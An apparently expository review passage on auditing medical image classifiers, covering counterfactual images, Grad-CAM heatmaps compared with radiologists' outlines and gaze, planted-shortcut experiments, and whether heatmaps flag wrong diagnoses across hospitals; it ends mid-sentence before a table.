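In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used generative models to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. From each skin image, a generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently went through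 thousands of these images, without knowing which version was which, and noted how the two versions differed.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Nearly all the classifiers treated darker pigment as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception had not been trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying skin lens, and on such images it treated darker pigment as evidence against melanoma. The classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the whole photograph, neither of which should affect the diagnosis.

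A heatmap would be badly suited to finding these effects. Colour balance has no location, so highlighting a region cannot represent it. Pigment and texture can occupy the same place, so when a heatmap highlights a lesion, the viewer cannot tell whether the network responded to its colour, border or pattern. With a counterfactual image, a dermatologist can name the property that changed.

The weakness of this method is that it relies on a second network, the generator, which may change something because the classifier responds to it or because the generator tends to draw images that way. DeGrave and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the two generated versions with each other instead of with the original, so that any bias in the generator would affect both. They also changed the training to discourage alterations that had no effect on the classifier. They still expect the generators'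 biases to influence how often each attribute appears, so these frequencies are only a rough guide to how much each classifier relies on an attribute.

Kelly and colleagues try to avoid the problem by not using a generator. They start with an image that the classifier classifies as healthy and find the most similar image that it classifies as diseased. ReX extracts the pixels that explain the diseased classification. The software then selects a small rectangle on the healthy image and gradually shifts the brightness of its pixels towards the values in those explanatory pixels. If the diagnosis does not change within a set limit, the software repeats the process with a larger rectangle.

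They tested this on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin images, and counted a success only if the diagnosis changed and the new image stayed close to the original. When complete explanations supplied the pixel values, the method succeeded on 85 percent of the brain slices within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It succeeded on 67 percent of the skin images, but at a looser limit of 0.48. Two generative methods also changed many diagnoses, but they usually altered the images much more. On skin images, they succeeded more often than the new method once larger changes were allowed. One of them, a generative adversarial network, turned different patients' scans into pictures that closely resembled each other, apparently because it had found a single pattern that reliably changed the classifier's diagnosis. This is an example of the generator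 bias that worries Kelly and colleagues.

Kelly and colleagues intend the method to expose behaviour that a radiologist may find absurd, such as a network outputting "tumour" after someone brightens a few pixels in a healthy brain. The edited images are not meant to look like real disease. The method is therefore more useful for auditing a classifier than for explaining a diagnosis to a doctor, who would learn what can fool the network but not necessarily what it normally uses. It also takes its pixel values and default location from another patient's image, so it may miss smaller changes or changes elsewhere.

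### From the network's causes to the patient's disease

None of these methods touches the second problem. Suppose that an experimenter has erased the drain from an X-ray, filled the gap with perfectly realistic lung, and seen the score collapse. This would prove that the drain caused the network's output. It still would not make the drain a cause, or even a direct sign, of the pneumothorax. The causal relationships run as follows:

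- Pneumothorax → air around the lung → dark area on the X-ray → network's output
- Pneumothorax → doctor inserts a drain → tube on the X-ray → network's output
- Pneumothorax → radiologist's report → training label

Both the dark area and the tube predict the label, so a network can learn to use either, and the tube is often easier to detect. The labels may make the network more likely to use the tube. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that ChestX-ray14 includes positive labels on images taken after treatment. In some of these, the tube may be the clearest feature that matches the label.

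More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) point out that every training set has opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the data. The paper suggests asking whether a given pathway will still exist where the software will be used. The pathway through the drain will not exist in an emergency department, where patients have their first X-ray before treatment.

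A small made-up network shows why a faithful heatmap would not reveal this. Suppose that its pneumothorax score has a bias of −3, that visible air adds 2, and that a drain adds 4:

| X-ray | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Air and drain (under treatment) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Air only (untreated) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Drain only (lung has re-expanded) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |

For the patient under treatment, a perfect heatmap would show the drain in strong red and the air in a weaker shade. The diagnosis would be correct, and the heatmap would accurately show what the network relied on. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same network misses the untreated patient and raises a false alarm for the one whose lung has recovered. An experimenter could discover the weights of 2 and 4 by editing the drain and the air separately, and could then predict both errors. But these edits can't establish whether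 a particular patient has air around the lung. That requires a radiologist's reading or a CT scan.

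## Comparison with radiologists' markings

Researchers can also test a heatmap without altering the image or the network, by comparing the coloured region with a radiologist's outline. Once the outlines exist, the comparison takes little work and produces a number that a doctor can interpret. But the number measures plausibility, meaning how well the heatmap matches the radiologist's judgment, and the choice of threshold, images and baseline can change it severalfold.

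### Overlap and hit rate

Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), compares the highlighted region $H$ with the expert's outline $M$. It divides the area they share by the area that either one covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(H \cap M)}{\text{area}(H \cup M)}$$

The overlap score is 1 when the heatmap's highlighted region matches the radiologist's outline exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. Because a heatmap has no sharp edge, the researcher must first choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted. The hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's brightest point falls inside the outline, needs no threshold.

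Both measures penalise a coarse grid. On a 320-pixel X-ray, each cell of DenseNet-121's final grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose that a map highlights every cell the finding touches and no others:

| Finding | Marked pixels | Highlighted pixels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule, 16 by 16 pixels, inside one cell | 256 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| Tube, 4 pixels wide, straight down one column of cells | 1,280 | 10,240 | 0.125 |
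| Heart, 128 by 128 pixels, half a cell out of line with the grid | 16,384 | 25,600 | 0.64 |

All three maps highlight the right cells, but the heart map's score is five times higher than the tube map's. The brightest point of an enlarged map usually lies near the centre of a cell. That point would fall inside the heart, but it could miss a nodule in the corner of its cell or a tube along the cell's edge.

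### From everyday photographs to chest X-rays

Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They drew a box around the highlighted region and counted an error if the network's top predicted class was wrong or if the box overlapped the object's true box by less than 0.5. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.51 percent, even though the object in a photograph is often large and central. CAM's error rate was 57.20 percent, but CAM needed an altered and retrained version of the network, so the small difference reflects the change in network as well as the change in method.

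*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough test of these heatmaps on medical images. Two radiologists outlined every labelled finding in CheXpert's validation set (234 X-rays) and test set (668 X-rays from 500 patients). These outlines, known as CheXlocalize, served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the findings in the test set and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference measures how well human experts do the same task.

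The study covered ten of CheXpert's 14 labels. It left out fractures and other pleural abnormalities because the test set had fewer than ten examples of each. It also left out pneumonia, because doctors diagnose it from more than the image, and "no finding", because it has no location. Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on three CNN designs, and Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally located findings best, so they used that combination for the comparison with radiologists.

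They scored only the cases in which the network had also detected the finding, so that its diagnostic errors would not lower the map's scores. Even so, Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five of the ten findings, and its hit rate was significantly lower for seven. In the July 2022 manuscript, its overlap averaged 26.6 percent below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4 percent below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 percent for overlap and 65.9 percent for hit rate. The journal version revises some of the figures.

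Grad-CAM sometimes located a finding poorly even when the network classified it accurately. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7 percent of cases.

Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, it was 56.1 percent higher. The radiologists' hit rate for consolidation was only 0.510, so this result partly reflects how poorly experts agree on where consolidation is. The radiologists' highest average overlap was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

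The study compared where heatmaps and radiologists located findings, and the radiologists knew beforehand which findings were present. *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Harvard Medical School's news article about the study, reports that heatmap tools underperformed radiologists in "image assessment", which could suggest that the study compared their diagnoses.

### The gap for each finding

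Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, repeated the hit-rate test on CheXlocalize with an EfficientNetV2-S, a more recent CNN. The table sets their Grad-CAM results beside the radiologists' hit rates from the original study:

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.805 |
| Support devices | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.661 |
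| Lung lesion | 0.850 | 0.216 | 0.634 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.596 |
| Widened heart and central chest | 0.957 | 0.392 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis | 0.870 | 0.406 | 0.464 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.718 | 0.308 | 0.410 |
| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 | 0.135 |
| Oedema | 0.769 | 0.650 | 0.119 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 | −0.006 |
| **Mean** | **0.814** | **0.376** | **0.438** |

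Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate is about 50 percent below the radiologists' in Wienholt and colleagues' study, compared with 29.4 percent below in Saporta and colleagues' original study. Both studies used the same explanation method and X-rays, so the difference must come from the network and the procedure. Saporta and colleagues averaged the maps from several saved versions of their network, which improved the hit rate for six of the ten findings. They also left out the cases their network missed, whereas Wienholt and colleagues describe scoring every outlined finding. The pneumothorax figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.5.

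### Small, scattered and oddly shaped findings

A radiologist who looked through the maps with Saporta and colleagues noticed that they tended to spill over anatomical boundaries and to merge several separate abnormalities into one large patch. The researchers then measured the size, number and shape of the outlined regions and fitted a separate regression for each feature. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient gives the predicted change in overlap between the lowest and the highest value:

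| Feature of the finding | Change in Grad-CAM's overlap |
|---|---|
| Larger area | +0.566 |
| More elongated | −0.425 |
| Less like a rectangle | −0.256 |
| More separate instances | −0.115 (not significant) |

The coarse grid would produce the first three results, and Saporta and colleagues also suspect it is the cause. The number of instances had no clear effect on Grad-CAM's scores, but the gap between its hit rate and the radiologists' widened as the number rose. Each regression used only one feature, so it cannot separate the effects of size and shape. The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because the table of hit rates still has a wide gap for an enlarged heart, which is a large, compact target.

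Heatmaps matched the radiologists' outlines better when the network was more confident. Across all findings, the rank correlation between the network's probability and the Grad-CAM heatmap's overlap with the outlines was 0.285. It was higher for some findings, including pleural effusion (0.690) and pneumothorax (0.734, from only 11 cases). Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction.

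Part of this correlation may come from the scoring. The analysis included cases the network got wrong, and when analysing the full dataset, the researchers blanked the map if the probability fell below a cut-off. A blank map of a diseased lung has zero overlap, so low confidence would lead to low overlap. A correlation of 0.285 is also too weak for a doctor to judge from the network's confidence whether a particular map is in the right place.

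### An overlap of 0.72

Some studies report much better matches. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines of lung tumours. That overlap equals the radiologists' best result on CheXlocalize. Several differences between the studies could contribute to the better match.

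The overlap of 0.72 reported by Nady and colleagues is easier to believe if most of the tumours were large, because they shrank each CT slice to 128 by 128 pixels. If a slice covers about 35 cm, a pixel is 2.7 mm wide and a 1 cm nodule is less than four pixels wide. If the nodule and the highlighted area are circles with the same centre, an overlap of 0.72 allows the highlighted circle to be only 18 percent wider than the nodule, or about two-thirds of a pixel. For a 5 cm tumour, the margin is more than three pixels. The study's networks also had only about three convolutional layers, which would leave a finer grid relative to the image than DenseNet-121's.

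If a developer crops an image around the lesion before giving it to the network, the lesion covers more of the heatmap's cells and lies nearer the centre, so even a crude heatmap will tend to highlight it. Nady and colleagues describe resizing the slices, not cropping them, so cropping probably does not explain their result.

If a study always keeps the brightest 20 percent of pixels, a heatmap cannot score above 0.25 on a lesion that covers 5 percent of the image, because $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$. Choosing the threshold that gives the best match raises the score. Saporta and colleagues reached similar conclusions with an automatic threshold and with one tuned on separate validation images. Nady and colleagues do not give a threshold in their account of the evaluation.

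Measured overlap with radiologists' markings can depend most on which images are counted. On CheXlocalize, Wienholt and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's average overlap was 0.227 when they counted only diseased images on which the map highlighted something. The average fell to 0.052 when they also counted images without the finding where the map highlighted an area, and images with the finding where the map was blank, because each of those cases scores zero.

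The CT evaluation used 912 slices from 24 patients, but half of the slices were labelled non-cancer and so had no tumour outline to match. If these had counted as zero, the average overlap could not have exceeded 0.5, so the 0.72 presumably describes only the cancer slices. Those came from 12 patients with 38 slices each, and neighbouring slices of one tumour look much alike. The evidence for such a high overlap is therefore much weaker than 912 images would suggest.

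### Five maps of the same polyp

Colonoscopy images make it possible to hold the network fixed and change only the explanation method. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026), in *endoExplain*, trained classifiers to detect polyps and set aside 1,000 images in which experts had outlined the polyp. Their main network, an EfficientNet-B0, gave 172 of these images a score of at least 0.90. They then checked how often the brightest point of each map fell outside the polyp:

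| Method | Brightest point outside the polyp |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% |
| Fixed blob in the centre of the image | 47.1% |
| Random map | 82.6% |

Grad-CAM did about as well as a blob drawn without using the image. Arun and colleagues had found a similar problem on chest X-rays, where the average of all markings matched or beat Grad-CAM. Without such a baseline, a hit rate of 49.4 percent could look like evidence that the heatmap locates polyps.

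EfficientNet-B0 has a pooling head, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have given the same map just before pooling. These maps therefore presumably came from slightly earlier in the network. A doctor could not tell from one of these maps that a small change in the software's settings could move the red patch onto the polyp.

HiResCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM varied. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained three network designs three times each and repeated the test on the same 172 images. Depending on the network, Grad-CAM missed the polyp in 10.5 to 93.0 percent of images and HiResCAM in 2.3 to 65.7 percent.

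The training data limit what these figures show about ordinary polyp detection. Of the 721 polyp images used for training, 702 showed polyps that a doctor had lifted with an injection of dyed fluid before removing them, while the outlined images showed ordinary polyps. The classifier's own test set contained only six ordinary polyps, and the network detected two of them. The network may have learned to recognise the dye. If so, a map that missed an ordinary polyp could have been correctly showing that the network relied on other parts of the image.

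### Where radiologists look

Eye-tracking records where a radiologist looked before concluding where the disease was, while an outline records only the conclusion. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists who each read the same 91 chest X-rays and dictated a report. They turned each reading into a map that was brightest where the radiologist looked longest.

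A simple correlation between maps was almost useless for this purpose. One radiologist's gaze correlated with the average of the other four at 0.632, but a plain filled-in outline of the lungs did just as well, at 0.637, because everyone looks mostly at the lungs. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore subtracted each map's correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays:

$$\text{corrected score} = r(\text{gaze on this X-ray}, \text{map}) - r(\text{average gaze}, \text{map})$$

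A positive score means the map resembles the gaze on this particular X-ray more than it resembles radiologists' general habits. The best Grad-CAM map scored 0.029 and the radiologists scored 0.028. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, Grad-CAM scored 0.529 and the radiologists scored 0.558.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's does. This is true on the first measure, but both scores are close to zero, so matching another radiologist is a low standard. The result also depended on a network with added attention gates, which learn to emphasise parts of the image. Grad-CAM on the same design without the gates scored −0.067 when the researchers combined its maps the same way.

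The researchers also combined the maps for all 14 labels with equal weight, so the result did not explain any single diagnosis. This combination matched the radiologists' gaze better than one using only the findings the network considered present, which makes sense because radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule out disease. But a map meant to explain an oedema score of 0.82 should not highlight an area just because a doctor would check it for a fracture.

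### Two readings of a mismatch

When a heatmap misses the lesion, the map may have misrepresented a network that used the lesion, or it may have correctly shown that the network used something else. A third possibility is that the network used another region and the map highlighted neither that region nor the lesion. Saporta and colleagues describe these possibilities and conclude that they cannot distinguish between them from their results. They call the first the "nightmare scenario" because a bad map might lead a hospital to reject a sound classifier.

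MedicalPatchNet, the classifier that Wienholt and colleagues designed, largely removes this ambiguity by making the map part of the diagnosis. It cuts a 512 by 512 pixel X-ray into 64 square patches and runs the same EfficientNetV2-S on each patch separately. If $z_{i,c}$ is the score of patch $i$ for finding $c$, the class score is the plain average:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_{i,c}$$

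The heatmap shows the 64 patch scores, with red for evidence for the finding and blue for evidence against it. Unlike the values in DenseNet-121's final grid, each score depends only on the pixels in its own patch, so covering one patch changes only that patch's contribution.

This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. On the ten CheXlocalize findings, the average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an EfficientNetV2-S that took the whole image as input. On all 14 CheXpert labels, it was 0.902 compared with 0.911, with the largest drop for pneumonia. The design cannot combine signs from distant parts of the chest, such as an enlarged heart together with haze in both lungs.

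MedicalPatchNet's average hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. It scored higher on four of the ten findings: pneumothorax (0.794), support devices (0.668), lung lesions (0.564) and pleural effusion (0.372). Grad-CAM scored higher on the other six. A second version of its map, which multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability, had a slightly lower average (0.471) but beat Grad-CAM on nine of the ten findings.

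Multiplying a whole map by one number cannot move its brightest point, so the two versions should have had identical hit rates. Wienholt and colleagues can also smooth their maps by running the network on shifted copies of the X-ray and averaging the resulting maps. They presumably measured the hit rates on these smoothed maps, which could explain the difference because each shifted copy has its own probability. Only the unshifted run produces the diagnosis, so a smoothed map is not an exact record of that run.

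With that reservation, MedicalPatchNet's misses help explain why heatmaps differ from radiologists' markings. Its strongest evidence lay outside the radiologists' outline about half the time, even though it classified the X-rays nearly as well as the ordinary network. Its map for an enlarged heart had a hit rate of only 0.269. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists outline the whole heart, while a network may be able to judge its size from the edges alone. So at least some of the mismatch probably arises because networks use different parts of the image from those radiologists mark, and a perfectly faithful heatmap would still show that difference.

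### When a good match misleads

A high score is equally hard to interpret. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a collection in which every X-ray with a fracture is marked with the letter R and every other X-ray with the letter L. A network trained on it could diagnose fractures by reading the letter. An explanation method that correctly highlighted the letter every time would then have a hit rate of zero, while a method that highlighted bones at random would score higher because it would sometimes land on the fracture.

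The colonoscopy results also show that a heatmap can match the markings without explaining the diagnosis. Eigen-CAM had the best hit rate on high-scoring images, but it highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class, so it would produce the same map for "polyp" and "no polyp".

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco also blanked out the top 20 percent of pixels in each map and recorded the change in the polyp score. Across all 1,000 outlined images, Eigen-CAM had the highest overlap with the polyps, at 0.269, but blanking out its top pixels raised the average score by 0.192. Blanking out the same number of pixels at random lowered it by 0.562. This comparison does not prove that the network ignored the polyps, because scattered gaps may damage an image more than one solid gap does.

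## Can a heatmap expose a wrong diagnosis or a shortcut?

Many developers offer heatmaps as a safeguard, arguing that a doctor will notice if the red patch lies on the wrong part of the X-ray and distrust the diagnosis. For this to work, the heatmap only has to look different when something is wrong, even if it traces the disease less accurately than a radiologist would. The fault may be in the whole network, if it has learned a shortcut, or in a single diagnosis by a network that is usually right.

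### Doctors, nurses and hospital markers

In an early example from the original Grad-CAM paper, heatmaps exposed a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but was only 82 percent accurate on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. Consistent with this, the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

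The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90 percent on a test set they describe as more balanced.

A rule based on gender alone would be right for about 86 percent of the original training pictures, but for only half of a perfectly balanced set. The heatmaps showed the researchers what to count, but it was the counts and the pattern of errors that confirmed the suspicion. The rise to 90 percent is weaker confirmation, because more varied training pictures might have helped for other reasons, and the paper does not state whether both accuracies come from the same test pictures.

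Heatmaps have also helped uncover shortcuts in chest X-ray classifiers. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a pneumonia classifier responded to hospital markers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that COVID-19 classifiers responded to image borders. Chapagai and colleagues cite both studies to explain why classifiers often do worse at a new hospital.

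Suppose a collection has 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30 percent of the patients at one and 1 percent at the other have pneumonia. A network that used a marker on the X-rays to recognise the hospital, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the whole collection but would do no better than chance within either hospital.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

These successes are little help in estimating how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because unnoticed shortcuts go unreported. Some researchers have therefore planted shortcuts in the training images, so that they know which shortcuts the network is likely to learn.

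Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, first trained a network to tell whether an artificial picture contained one cross or two. In the 500 training pictures, a small square always appeared in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The researchers then tested the network on new pictures with the corners swapped, so a network that relied on the square would get every one wrong and have an AUROC of 0.

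They trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way and in several ways that used outlines of the crosses to discourage it from relying on anything else. They then averaged its Integrated Gradients maps over 500 new pictures:

| Training | Performance on new pictures | Did the map highlight the square? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AUROC of 0 | Yes |
| On pictures with the pixels around the crosses shuffled | Good | Yes |
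| With a penalty if the surroundings changed the network's internal values | Good | No |
| With a penalty on gradients outside the crosses | Unstable, but not misled by the square | No |

The map highlighted the square for the ordinary network, correctly showing that it relied on the shortcut. But it also highlighted the square for the network trained on shuffled surroundings, which could not have learned the shortcut and classified new pictures well. Someone who judged the networks by their maps would have wrongly rejected the second network along with the first.

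Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from public collections of X-rays. In one, the disease was correlated with the hospital where the image was taken, and in the other with the view of the chest. In both tasks, the correlation in the test images differed from the one in the training images. To score a map, they kept its brightest pixels, as many as there were inside an expert's outline, and measured how much they overlapped with the outlined area.

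Training with the outlines improved performance on the test images, but the networks whose maps matched the outlines better did not consistently perform better. Viviano and colleagues had expected a strong relationship, as in the pictures of crosses. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people could find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty.

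To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it had not assigned to the target class, added the tag and ran it again. If $j$ is the target class, the score is

$$\Pr(\text{prediction with tag} = j \mid \text{prediction without tag} \neq j)$$

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this probability was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. Because this test changes the image itself, it establishes what the network uses without relying on a heatmap.

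The researchers then compared the maps of the two kinds of network, using the structural similarity index (SSIM) from the randomisation tests. Three comparisons correspond to three situations:

- **The user suspects the tag.** Does the faulty network's map of a tagged image highlight only the tag?
- **The user does not know about the tag.** On images without it, do the faulty and normal networks produce different maps?
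- **The network is normal.** Does its map of a tagged image nevertheless resemble the faulty network's map?

The heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes to a user who already suspected them, but they were less effective for the blur. No method reliably revealed a shortcut that the user did not already know about. Some heatmaps also wrongly suggested that a normal network relied on a shortcut.

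Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw a smoothed gradient heatmap, a ranking of influential training pictures, or scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts such as stripes.

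Without the warning that there might be something to find, none of the explanations helped people detect the faulty networks. Even with it, the heatmaps didn't help. Only the concept scores did, and only when the shortcut was visible.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which presents another evaluation method, argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But a statistically detectable difference between two networks' explanations may still be of little use to a doctor, who sees only one network and has no shortcut-free copy for comparison.

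Neither Viviano and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues tested Grad-CAM. The heatmap methods they tested mostly use pixel-level gradients, so their results cannot establish how often Grad-CAM misses shortcuts or raises false alarms. But Grad-CAM's formula implies some of the same problems.

### Why some shortcuts do not show

A shortcut is easiest to miss when it is absent from the image being explained. If a feature map responds only to a hospital tag, its values are zero on an X-ray without one, so it adds nothing to the heatmap, whatever its weight. A user could look through heatmaps of hundreds of untagged X-rays without seeing any sign that a tag would change the network's diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who suspect a visible shortcut to make heatmaps of images that contain it, for the class that the shortcut predicts.

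When the shortcut is present, its position matters. Suppose that a network with a pooling head and a 10 by 10 grid has a bias of −3. Signs of disease in four cells add 0.5 each, or 2 in total, and a shortcut adds another 2. The score is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Without the shortcut, the score would be −1 and the probability 0.27, so the shortcut decides the diagnosis. After rescaling, the heatmap has these values:

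| Position of the shortcut | Disease cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| One corner cell | 0.25 | 1 in the corner, 0 elsewhere |
| Spread evenly over all 100 cells | 1 | 0.04 |
| Spread evenly over the four disease cells | 1 | 0 |
| No shortcut | 1 | 0 |

Only the corner shortcut is obvious in the heatmap. If the shortcut is spread over the whole image, each cell's share is too small to see next to the disease, although the shares add up to half of the positive evidence. If the shortcut lies over the disease, the heatmap is identical to that of a network with no shortcut. A chest drain over a collapsed lung can cause this problem.

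Many real shortcuts have no clear location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the texture or contrast of the whole X-ray. Other shortcuts, such as a marker from a hospital where few patients have the disease, provide evidence against it, so the ReLU would keep them off the displayed map.

A viewer also has to recognise that the highlighted feature is irrelevant. A letter in the corner of the image is clearly not a sign of pneumonia, but a highlighted patch over the lower lung is much harder to judge, because the network might be responding to fluid, breast tissue or the way the patient was positioned.

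### Wrong diagnoses at three sites

A network that doesn't rely on an obvious shortcut still misclassifies some images. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to study photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, and found that seemingly unreasonable predictions often had reasonable explanations. This is useful to a developer who already knows the answer was wrong, but it suggests that a doctor may not be able to recognize a wrong diagnosis by looking for a strange heatmap.

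Chapagai and colleagues tested this hope in November 2026 with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches that exchange information. They trained both networks on ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

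Both networks still ranked patients reasonably well at the new sites. For eight findings shared with Stanford, DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But the cut-offs chosen on NIH images transferred badly. At Stanford, the network detected less than 1 percent of oedema cases, compared with 42 percent at the NIH. Between 47 and 64 percent of the findings it reported were false positives, depending on the site, so a warning beside those findings would have been valuable.

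As in earlier studies, the maps located disease poorly. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5 percent for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 percent for the ViT, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists. The rate also varied greatly by finding. For DenseNet-121, it was 96.4 percent for an enlarged heart in the NIH images and 5.3 percent for thickening of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) in the Hanoi images.

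To turn a heatmap into an automatic warning, the researchers measured how far it concentrated on the chest. They outlined a region around the lungs and heart and calculated what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the region}}{\text{share of the image inside the region}}$$

If the region covers 60 percent of the image and contains 90 percent of the heat, $E$ is 1.5. A map with the same value everywhere has an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the size of the region matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

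They compared this with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its probability $p$ and the cut-off $t$ for that finding:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a probability of 0.82 and a cut-off of 0.3, $m$ is about 2.4. The researchers tested whether each of $E$ and $m$ was higher for correct reported findings than for false ones. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the measure separates the two groups no better than chance. The table also gives the change in AUROC when the researchers added $E$ to a warning system that already used $m$ and the agreement between the network's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted this system on separate NIH patients.

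| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121: confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121: heatmap | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121: change from adding the heatmap | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT: heatmap | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT: change from adding the heatmap | +0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

At the NIH, DenseNet-121's heatmaps were slightly worse than chance at separating correct findings from false ones. For both networks at all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding the heatmap to the warning system. In Hanoi, adding it made DenseNet-121's warnings significantly worse.

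In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the findings DenseNet-121 reported were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered that share to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to only 50.3 percent. At the NIH, selecting findings by heatmap concentration left a higher share of false findings than keeping them all.

Most of DenseNet-121's false positives had heat in the chest, like its correct findings. The median $E$ was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both groups at every site. With a pooling head, the map only spreads the score over the image, so a confident false positive also has strong positive evidence, usually in the lungs or heart.

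### How the same check can point in opposite directions

DenseNet-121's heatmaps were somewhat informative in Hanoi, but using them there made the warnings worse because the warning system had learned its rule at the NIH. Among findings reported with the same confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be false at the NIH but more likely to be correct in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods that work differently from Grad-CAM, showed a similar change between the two sites.

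A change in the mix of findings can produce such a reversal even if the heatmaps carry no information about any one finding. Suppose that a network reports only two findings and that each always has the same concentration:

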